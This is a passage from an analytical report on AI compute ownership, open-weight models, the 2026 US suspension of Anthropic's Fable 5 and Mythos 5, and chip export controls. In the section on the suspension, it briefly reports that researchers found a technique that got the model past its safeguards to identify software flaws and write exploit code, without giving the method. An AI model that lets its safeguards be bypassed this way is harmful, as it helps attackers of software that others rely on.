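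| Company and period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that publish most of their models, and their spending totals come from stock-market filings. Z.ai's final training runs cost roughly $27 million, which many governments could afford. But a government that budgeted only for those runs would leave out seven-eighths of what Z.ai spent on compute for research and development.

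Latecomers might save money on experiments by copying what the leaders have found to work, so Denain and Wu expected them to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent if its Hailuo video models are excluded. Three companies are too few to show whether the expectation is correct.

The split matters for the danger of being outnumbered because it suggests that the need to keep serving customers does little to restrain a trainer. If Anthropic divided its chips as it divided its spending in 2025, about 700,000 H100 equivalents were doing research and development at the end of that year. By the cautious estimate in the hardware calculations, 30,000 H100s could run about 200,000 copies of Ergo, so 700,000 could run nearly five million. Anthropic would have to interrupt its research to do this, but it could keep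 serving all its customers.

Switching chips between training and serving customers is already routine. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest. The same machines can presumably serve customers in the afternoon and help train the next model at night.

### Chips in homes and offices

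Epoch's ownership figures cover the leading AI chips but not laptops or phones. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 70 to 80 million of the 200 to 220 million personal computers in use in the United States had hardware suited to AI. These included about 40 million recent Macs and 20 to 25 million machines with Nvidia RTX graphics cards.

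They assumed that each computer could do 150 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 2,000 trillion for an H100-class chip, and that American data centres had about 14 million such chips:

(70 million × 150) ÷ (14 million × 2,000) ≈ 0.38

On paper, the computers have more than a third as much capacity as the country's data centres. That is equivalent to about five million H100s, nearly as many as the five laboratories used in December 2025. But the average computer has only about 0.075 of the capacity of an H100, so matching OpenAI alone would take about 23 million of them.

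Most of this capacity is also hard to use, because a family asks too few questions at once to fill a batch. A gaming card that runs the 27-billion-parameter model one request at a time does about five trillion useful operations a second, less than 3 per cent of its maximum. Laptops run out of battery, and their owners switch them off.

Dunnmon and colleagues had a more modest use in mind, in which a program called a router would send easy questions to a small model on the user's computer and hard ones to a data centre. They cite a study in which models of up to 20 billion parameters correctly answered 88.7 per cent of single chat and reasoning questions. They estimate that routing could let the country answer two to four times as many such questions. The estimate doesn't cover long tasks for AI agents, where small models do much worse.

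Their article is also advocacy, recommending tax breaks for companies that move inference onto customers' devices and presenting the result as an American advantage over China. Under this scheme, owning the device might not give the user much control. A software company that operates the router decides which questions stay on the laptop and which go to its servers, and it can change the rules with an update. A user who installs an open-weight model separately avoids this problem but has to do more of the work.

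Some indirect evidence suggests that more people are running models on personal computers. Air Street Press's *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 998 research papers that cited Apple chips in 2026, up from 741 in 2025, and attributed the increase partly to local inference. However, researchers are not typical computer users, and a paper may mention a Mac even if nobody ran a language model on it.

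### Who uses open-weight models

OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to companies that host models. According to Mozilla, eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models in August 2026, measured in tokens, were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google in the number of requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

OpenRouter's records can't show how many people own suitable hardware, because the requests it counts go to hosting companies' machines. The records leave out people who run DeepSeek on a server at home, as well as people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. OpenRouter also makes it easy to switch between models, so it probably attracts customers who care a lot about price. Open-weight models' share of all AI use may therefore be much lower than their share on OpenRouter.

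Cloutier and colleagues reported in August 2026 that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's developer service had handled at the end of March. If all of these were output tokens from the 27-billion-parameter model, about 26,000 fully used H100s could produce them. Gaming cards that each handled one request at a time could do the same work, but it would take about 4.6 million of them running day and night. The real numbers would differ, since Fireworks runs many models and much of the volume is probably input, which is quicker to process. Still, the comparison shows why people who choose an open-weight model usually rent the hardware.

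Open weights still give customers who rent hardware some protection against a price rise by the model's maker, but not against a general shortage of chips. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its list prices for output 2.3- to 4.6-fold, the first such rise by a maker of open-weight models in Mozilla's records. A customer who objected could look for another company that hosted the same weights. But all hosting companies need chips, and Epoch reported in May that the price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 per cent in 2026. A rise of that size would increase a hospital's bill for renting eight H100s all year from $140,000 to about $182,000. A customer who had bought a server before the shortage would avoid both price rises until the server needed replacing.

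#### A survey of developers

Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,411 software developers in 2026 and found that 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones. Half used both, 29 per cent used only open models and 21 per cent used only closed ones. These three groups total 100 per cent, so the figures describe developers who already use AI models, not developers in general. A developer who sends requests to Fireworks would presumably count as a user of open models, as would one who runs them on a workstation.

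Developers were less successful at turning open models into finished products. Open models reached production, meaning a product or service in actual use, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. These were the five most frequently cited obstacles to using open models, with poor model performance included for comparison:

| Obstacle | Developers who named it |
|---|---|
| Cost of infrastructure or compute | 27 per cent |
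| Security, privacy or legal compliance | 26 per cent |
| Maintenance and updates | 24 per cent |
| Difficulty of deploying, hosting or scaling | 23 per cent |
| Lack of specialised support | 22 per cent |
| Model not good enough | 17 per cent |

Respondents named compute cost most often, but its lead over security is well within the margin of error. In South Asia, more respondents named security (39 per cent) than cost (28 per cent).

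Mozilla attributes the 12-point shortfall mainly to poor tools. Larger companies were better at getting closed models into production, but size made little difference with open ones, which suggests that money alone doesn't solve the problem. Developers who had given up on open models were about as likely to mention cost as those who still used them, but they complained more about the work of keeping a model running. Mozilla has an interest in open-source AI and would probably rather blame the tools than the models, though the low figure for poor model performance supports its view.

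A small organisation therefore needs staff as well as hardware to be independent. A charity given a suitable server might still go back to a closed service within a year because nobody there could install security updates or find out why the model had stopped responding. An outside contractor could do this work, but the charity would then depend on the contractor.

### Whether control is rarer than access

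These records suggest that, for large models, open weights are widely available, hardware to run them is scarcer, and hardware under the user's own control is scarcer still. Anyone may download Ergo, but in 2023 the six big cloud companies had AI chips for rent in only 30 countries, and many of those chips were too old and small to run such a model well. Customers in other countries could rent chips abroad if they accepted foreign jurisdiction. Organisations that own a suitable server share the 29 per cent of chips not held by the five largest owners, and other cloud companies and AI developers may well own most of that 29 per cent.

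About a third of American computers have hardware suited to AI, and many phones can run a model of a few billion parameters. In much of the world, devices that can run small models may be easier to find than a local data centre with AI chips. The 2023 census found no cloud regions in East Africa, but Mozilla describes farmers there who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model stored on the phone.

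## Cases in which access to models was withdrawn

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, one of which had been on general sale for only three days. Most customers went without that model for 19 days, which gives some evidence of what people do when they lose access to a frontier model. A few other disputes from 2025 and 2026 involved different dangers. In most of them, the strongest party was a government with power over the service's supplier.

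### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software.

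On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that it came in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

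The government feared that hostile users could get past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code that exploited one. Officials also complained about Anthropic's response to their concerns, which one official called "recklessness" (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Politico reported that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily (cited in Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

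Anthropic replied that the technique gave users no special ability. In its own tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so a government that recalled models over one narrow bypass would stop almost all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding. But if Kimi K2.7 could do the same work, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get by downloading that model.

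The government's real motive is uncertain. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman lists three rival explanations: the bypass, an earlier quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and a claim that Anthropic had given a South Korean telephone company a powerful version of the model without White House permission. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, notes that the government had neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis. Customers therefore had no rule for predicting which model might be withdrawn next.

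Access came back in stages:

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Any customer | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customer | No customer |
| 26–30 June | No customer | More than 100 US organisations |
| From 1 July | Any customer | Selected US organisations, with others waiting |

#### What Anthropic gave in return

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

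In its own list, Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, staff to help test them, and a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. The company had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so some of this would probably have happened anyway.

In Emerson's terms, the government had power over Anthropic because Anthropic depended on its permission to sell. That dependence was greater at the time because Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Selling them would be harder if officials might switch off its best product at any moment. Anthropic gave way within three weeks, even though it had large amounts of compute and the weights of a frontier model.

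The settlement made the service worse for some customers. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging. A programmer in Lisbon may therefore get an answer from a weaker model because of terms that a company and a government in another country negotiated. Someone running an open-weight model would not have to accept the new filter.

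### Who lost what

Most customers who lost access to Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8, the model they had used the week before. Opus 4.8 scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs. It scored 1.6 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1, another programming test, largely because Fable 5's safeguards had redirected one run in five to Opus 4.8.

Greenberg Traurig advised companies that had built Fable into their own products to look for every program that might call the suspended models, including sales systems and coding tools that automatically adopt the latest version. Switching to another model could also require new checks on data handling and promises to clients. If the suspension had come a year after the release, many more firms would have faced this work.

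The organisations using Mythos 5 to defend software probably lost the most, because they were in a contest with attackers. For the first two weeks of the suspension, every customer lost access, so none gained an advantage over another. On 26 June, more than 100 American organisations got the model back. A bank in Toronto then had weaker tools than a New York bank that had regained access, a disadvantage it had not faced while the model was suspended for everyone.

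#### Whether chips would have helped

Owning chips would not have kept Fable or Mythos running, because only Anthropic could supply the weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own much of the world's AI chips and offered Fable through their clouds, but their customers still lost access to it. A foreign government with an equally large data centre would have lost access too.

The chips could have run a different model. A compressed copy of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, for example, fits on a server with eight H100s, which would have cost about $7,300 to rent for the whole 19 days at $2 per chip per hour. A firm worried only about a short interruption could therefore store a copy of the weights and rent a server when it needs one, instead of paying about $140,000 a year to keep one ready.

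Keeping a copy of a model on disk and renting chips to run it was a cheap safeguard that worked in June 2026 because the order affected two models and didn't restrict chip rental. If a government ordered cloud companies to refuse foreign customers, the copy would be useless to those customers unless they had another machine to run it on. Even without such an order, a longer suspension of several companies' models could send thousands of customers looking for chips in the same week. A hospital that can't wait for chips, or can't send patients' records to a rented server, has a stronger reason to own the hardware.

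### Open-weight substitutes in June 2026

Z.ai began releasing GLM-5.2 the day after the suspension. The company took advantage of the coincidence, and its shares rose by more than 30 per cent on the Monday. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) listed four open-weight models, from Cohere, Moonshot and Z.ai, that were available as replacements within days. DeepSeek V4 Pro had been available since April.

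GLM-5.2 was good enough to replace the models people had used a few months earlier, but not to replace Fable. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2 as about six months behind the frontier. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a newsletter article, reports a ranking of AI agents in which Fable 5 came first with an Elo rating of 1,587, Opus 4.8 second with 1,356 and GLM-5.2 third. The 231-point gap means Fable should win about 79 per cent of comparisons with Opus and at least that share against GLM-5.2.

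That ranking also explains why the suspension was an easy test for users. The best open-weight model was a little worse than Opus 4.8, which every Anthropic customer could still use without installing anything. Users needed open weights only if they wanted to save money or stop depending on Anthropic or the US government. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) gives prices per million output tokens of $50 for Fable 5 and $3.48 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a fourteenfold difference.

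GLM-5.2 was also largely beyond the reach of the government that had stopped Fable. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai purportedly trained it entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and its licence allows anyone to use it. It carried a different political risk, because Chinese officials were reportedly discussing limits on foreign access to their country's best models, though such limits could not erase copies that people had already downloaded.

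### Where the users went

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can record which model helped with a pull request (a proposed code change). Hua found 297 developers who had named Fable 5 in at least one public pull request during its first three days on sale, and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable.

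The Fable users changed models within a day. These are the shares of their Claude-assisted pull requests that named Fable 5:

| Period | Share naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Three days before the suspension | 82.3 per cent |
| During the suspension | 0.9 per cent |
| 2–15 July, after access returned | 26.9 per cent |

During the suspension, 74.6 per cent of these pull requests named Opus 4.8 instead.

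The Fable users' work hardly suffered by Hua's measure, the share of a developer's proposed changes that became part of the program within seven days. Access to Fable raised that share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval −1.4 to 4.3). The Fable users also opened about as many pull requests during the suspension (5.0 a day each) as before the release (4.8), although Hua had no reliable comparison group for that count.

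The effect was small partly because more than nine in ten proposed changes were already being merged within a week, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers had approved and merged 95 per cent themselves, so the measure reflects their satisfaction rather than the quality of the code. It also leaves out any time that Fable saved them. Hua suggests that developers mostly give AI tools jobs that the older model can already do, which would make them more like the clinic writing letters than the builder bidding for a contract.

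For these developers, V_new − V_own may have been small, meaning that losing the newest model made little difference, but this was because they could use another Anthropic model. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effect of losing one model, but almost no evidence about the effect of losing a supplier. If Anthropic had closed the developers' accounts, or if the order had covered all its models, they would have had to use another company's model or an open-weight one, and might have noticed a much bigger difference.

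The figures for July are harder to interpret. Only about a quarter of the pull requests named Fable again, which might mean many developers had found they could do without it. But Anthropic initially let subscribers use only half their weekly allowance on Fable, and it had just released another model, Sonnet 5. A third of the July pull requests named no model, mostly because of one developer's settings, so Fable's true share could be higher.

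Hua also couldn't detect developers who moved to open-weight models. Only 6.7 per cent of the Fable users' pull requests mentioned Claude during the suspension, the same share as before Fable's release. The developers could have written the rest with any tool or none.

#### Traffic on OpenRouter

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog article, looked for such moves in OpenRouter's weekly traffic. These are some of the shares, in per cent of tokens sent to the models:

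| Week | Anthropic | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 19.1 | 0 | 28.9 | 10.5 |
| 9–15 June | 20.7 | 0 | 24.5 | 8.7 |
| 16–22 June | 17.7 | 4.7 | 25.3 | 7.7 |
| 23–29 June | 17.6 | 6.7 | 22.1 | 7.3 |

The article concludes that Z.ai took most of the share that Anthropic lost, but its daily figures suggest a smaller gain. The weekly figures seem to count only GLM-5.2, although Z.ai's older GLM-5.1 was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2 per cent of the total. With both models included, Z.ai's share rose by between five and six points.

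Anthropic's loss was also modest. Its traffic fell about 5 per cent, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of Fable's release to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, which was still roughly a fifth more than in the week before the release. Its share fell because other companies' traffic grew faster.

Even the modest shift may have had little to do with the suspension. A cheap and capable new model would have attracted users in any month, and DeepSeek lost more of its share than Anthropic did, although nobody had suspended its models. Gordon reports that Chinese companies already had the four most popular models on OpenRouter the week before. The figures show at most that GLM-5.2 gained users quickly and that some of them may have lost access to Fable. The tally ends on 29 June, so it can't show whether they went back.

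A longer interruption could have had quite different effects, because a large company can barely finish the security checks for a new model in 19 days, let alone move its work to one. The suspension also gave companies and governments a reason to prepare for another suspension, and preparations made in the autumn wouldn't appear in June's traffic. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, describes businesses around the world reassessing their dependence on American technology, though businesses that reassess don't always go on to buy an alternative.

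### Other disputes over access

The other cases offer even less evidence about users, because nobody compared the people affected with a similar group. Most also involve the same government, and two involve Anthropic again. They still help show which parties could force others to back down.

#### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI announced it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report, says only a small group of vetted partners could use the model, and that OpenAI shared their details with the authorities. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called the process less than optimal but complied.

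GPT-5.6 was available to the vetted partners but not to their competitors. Nobody lost a model they had been using, so the danger for the excluded firms was being outmatched. An open-weight model would have let an excluded firm continue its work, but it wouldn't have closed the gap with firms that had GPT-5.6.

The government had leverage over OpenAI, apparently without needing to issue an order. An executive order signed earlier in June had set up voluntary early access to frontier models for officials, but OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic, which had reportedly refused a request. Once a government has carried out a threat, its later requests are harder to refuse. This illustrates Emerson's point that power can exist without anyone using it, so a list of formal bans would understate how often governments restrict models.

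#### Allied governments and Mythos

Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing before the June order, according to Gordon. Canada's government had received access earlier that month (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*). All of them needed an invitation from Anthropic, and after 12 June they also needed the US government's permission. American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still working with the US government to extend access to its foreign partners.

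US allies faced both losing access to models and being attacked by adversaries with better ones, and the second problem is harder for them to solve. A ministry can run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but open-weight models at that time were months behind the best models at hacking, so its attackers might have a better one. The US government had leverage over its allies because it controlled a model developer that had no close substitute.

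Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences. That would protect it from a quarrel with Anthropic but not from a decision in Washington, as the restriction of GPT-5.6 showed within a fortnight. In Emerson's theory, another supplier reduces dependence only if the same party doesn't control both. Models from Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada or the Chinese companies come closer to meeting this condition, though Froman notes that the open alternatives are somewhat behind the frontier and carry their own risks.

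Some European lawmakers called the American power to withdraw access a "kill switch" and argued for more European control over AI. Building data centres would give Europe only part of that control. It could run open-weight models without foreign permission, but it would still need Anthropic and the US government to agree before running Mythos.

#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted contracts that let it use AI models "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's wording, President Trump ordered all federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. In early March, the Pentagon named Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models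 in government work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

The Pentagon saw a danger in letting a supplier dictate terms. Anthropic had enough leverage to withhold its agreement, but not enough to make the Pentagon accept its conditions. Unlike most customers, which can only take their business elsewhere, the state could also damage the company's business with other customers.

The government still wanted some access to Anthropic's models. Bove reports that federal agencies were among the organisations that got access to Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic's leverage over the government therefore seems to have depended on how much better its model was than the alternatives. That leverage may have been greater for finding software flaws than for the uses in the original dispute.

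If the Pentagon had been able to download the weights of an equally good model, Anthropic's objections to surveillance would not have stopped it from using that model for surveillance. A licence might have forbidden such use, but the model's developer could not have seen what the military was doing or stopped it. Davidson and his colleagues worry about AI replacing soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. A company that trains a model and can refuse to let it be used is a weak substitute for those people, and it loses that ability when it publishes the weights.

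#### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

A similar dispute had arisen earlier over cloud services. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both statements could be true, since Khan could have lost his account while the court kept its contract.

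The danger in this case was losing access, and the US government held the leverage through its power over an American company. Email is much easier to replace than a frontier model, because a message sent from another provider's server works just as well. The case matters for AI mainly because of where the service ran. If a court ran an open-weight model in an American company's cloud, sanctions could make that company close the account, and the court would have to find another provider quickly unless it had its own server.

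## Public rules and company decisions on chips and downloadable models

A court that owns its server still depends on rules that let someone sell it chips and on someone's decision to publish a model. US chip rules at first targeted mainly large training clusters, but they now also restrict who may run models and where. Governments have done much less to control downloadable weights, partly because they can do little about files that people around the world already have. New weights come from a few companies, most of which publish them for commercial reasons that could change.

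### The Diffusion rule of January 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the most detailed official scheme so far for deciding which chips and models need control. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, could buy almost nothing. Buyers in other countries faced restrictions that depended on how many chips they ordered.

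The last column applies the earlier estimates for running Amazon's Ergo and for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

| Buyer outside the allied and embargoed countries | Limit | What the chips could do |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation, each year, without a licence | About 1,700 H100s | Run about 11,000 copies of Ergo, or complete 6 per cent of the training run in 100 days |
| All ordinary buyers in one country, to the end of 2027 | About 50,000 H100s | Run about 330,000 copies, or complete the training run in 60 days |

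Officials therefore treated a hospital or university server as harmless and a cluster able to train a frontier model as a source of power. The rule did not distinguish between training models and running them. An organisation with 11,000 copies of a capable model could easily outnumber the residents in the planning dispute, but it needed no licence because it was too small to train a rival to the best American models.

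The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It did not cover open weights, and it exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, since restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. Each strong open release would therefore have reduced the number of closed models the rule covered. According to figures Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December 2026, most of the Claude models released that year fell below the 10²⁶ threshold, so the rule would not have covered them either.

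On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion rule and not enforce it. According to *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), the administration also issued guidance on the penalties for letting American chips be used "in training and inference with Chinese AI models", which includes running a model as well as training one. American companies have since run Chinese models openly without punishment, although a literal reading of that phrase might worry a clinic that runs Qwen on an Nvidia card.

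### Selling China chips for running models

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US limits on exports to China. Those limits mainly concerned arithmetic speed, so the company made the chip slower at arithmetic but kept its memory fast. The formulas for reading weights and doing arithmetic give the chip's speeds for the compressed 27-billion-parameter model from the hardware calculations.

| | H20 | H100 |
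|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 terabytes a second | 3.35 terabytes a second |
| 16-bit operations a second | 148 trillion | 990 trillion |
| Tokens a second for one user | 235 | 197 |
| Requests needed to keep the arithmetic units busy | 12 | 95 |
| Maximum tokens a second, all users | 2,700 | 18,000 |
| Chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days | About 200,000 | About 30,000 |

The H20 is faster than the H100 for a single user, but it is poor for training and far slower in a busy service that handles short texts. Its disadvantage shrinks when models reason at length, because the chip must then read a large amount of cached data from earlier tokens to generate each new one, and batching can't share that work between users.

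The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that the United States should sell China enough chips to keep its developers reliant on American technology. In Emerson's terms, selling preserves a dependence that the seller can use later, while a ban makes the buyer look for another source. Supporters of sales also argued that Chinese customers who can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which will use the money to make better chips.

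Opponents think the capacity to run models is too valuable to sell. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the policy research institute IAPS, compares compute to oil and points out that companies need it for experiments, artificial training data, reinforcement learning and serving users, as well as for pre-training. If AI agents become reliable workers, a country with more chips will in effect have more workers. IAPS also disputes the claim that scarcity helped Chinese developers by forcing them to be efficient, arguing that if having less compute were an advantage, companies would be selling their chips instead of competing to buy more.

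An article published by CEPA argues more narrowly that controls should concentrate on the hardware gap in frontier training. Even by that standard, the H20 is hard to treat as harmless. By the earlier estimates, generating attempts, which is inference, can take between 57 and 84 per cent of the chip time in reinforcement learning. A Chinese developer could pre-train a model on other chips and use H20s for much of the training that follows.

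#### From the H20 to the H200

The administration soon stopped relying on the distinction between training and running hardware. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic performance, has more memory, and is good for both training and running models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The conditions in the Federal Register limited shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the quantity sold for use in the United States, and required the buyer to screen remote users.

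Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba (Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle 2026, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*). But in July, a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

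Beijing was now the main obstacle to getting H200s into China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing admitted the first H200s case by case in August and required companies to keep most of the chips allowed under their American licenses outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) attributes the restrictions to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of compute.

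Beijing gave up a lot of computing power for independence. The stored chips could have formed 20 clusters of the size needed for the example training run. Huawei hoped to make about as many top-tier chips in all of 2026 as were in storage, and CEPA judges Huawei's chips weaker than Nvidia's for frontier training. Beijing's choice suggests that it took the threat of a future cut-off seriously, perhaps because Washington had already stopped H20 sales once. A seller that wants to keep a customer dependent has to convince the customer that supplies will continue, and using its leverage even briefly undermines that confidence.

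On 17 November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Congress was meanwhile preparing stricter laws. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making machines, and the Chip Security Act would require chips to be tracked. None had become law by 4 December.

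#### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could get around the limits on shipments by renting chips in other countries. The Commerce Department closed much of this route on 19 November by requiring data centres abroad to get a licence if they supply "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China. The chair of the House committee on China welcomed the end of a loophole that China had "been exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) puts the licence threshold at 12 million points of processing performance, or about 760 H100s at about 15,800 points each.

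Those 760 chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but they could run about 5,000 copies of Ergo. A limit that low makes sense only if officials also care about running models, experiments or smaller training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives a simpler reason, which is to stop people from renting machines to get around the restrictions on buying them.

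The same rule affects chip buyers who have nothing to do with China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that advanced chips now need a licence for export to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent company can qualify for an exclusion if the exporter reports the sale. A São Paulo hospital that orders a server with eight H100s may therefore need a US licence, while an American cloud company can install the same server nearby without one. Under the Diffusion rule, the hospital could have bought 1,700 chips a year without a licence. The new rule makes renting from an American company easier than owning, even though renting leaves the hospital more exposed to American sanctions.

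### Locating or disabling a chip after sale

A licence controls a chip only until the exporter hands it over, so officials want evidence from the chip itself of where it goes next. One method measures how long the chip takes to reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can't be more than about 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server, but a slow one shows very little about where it is.

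According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best and can't show who is using the chip. Nvidia's system relies on signed reports from the chip, which only newer generations support, and a well-resourced adversary might be able to fake a permitted location.

Nvidia introduced its monitoring software in 2025 as optional for customers. Less than a year later, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the software's records are used in US government audits. The software covered more than 100,000 chips by then. Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start or what would happen to a company that refused.

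The requirement applies to cloud companies, so a hospital with its own server is not covered. The Chip Security Act would extend to advanced AI chips shipped abroad in general, using inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but one of its sponsors said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

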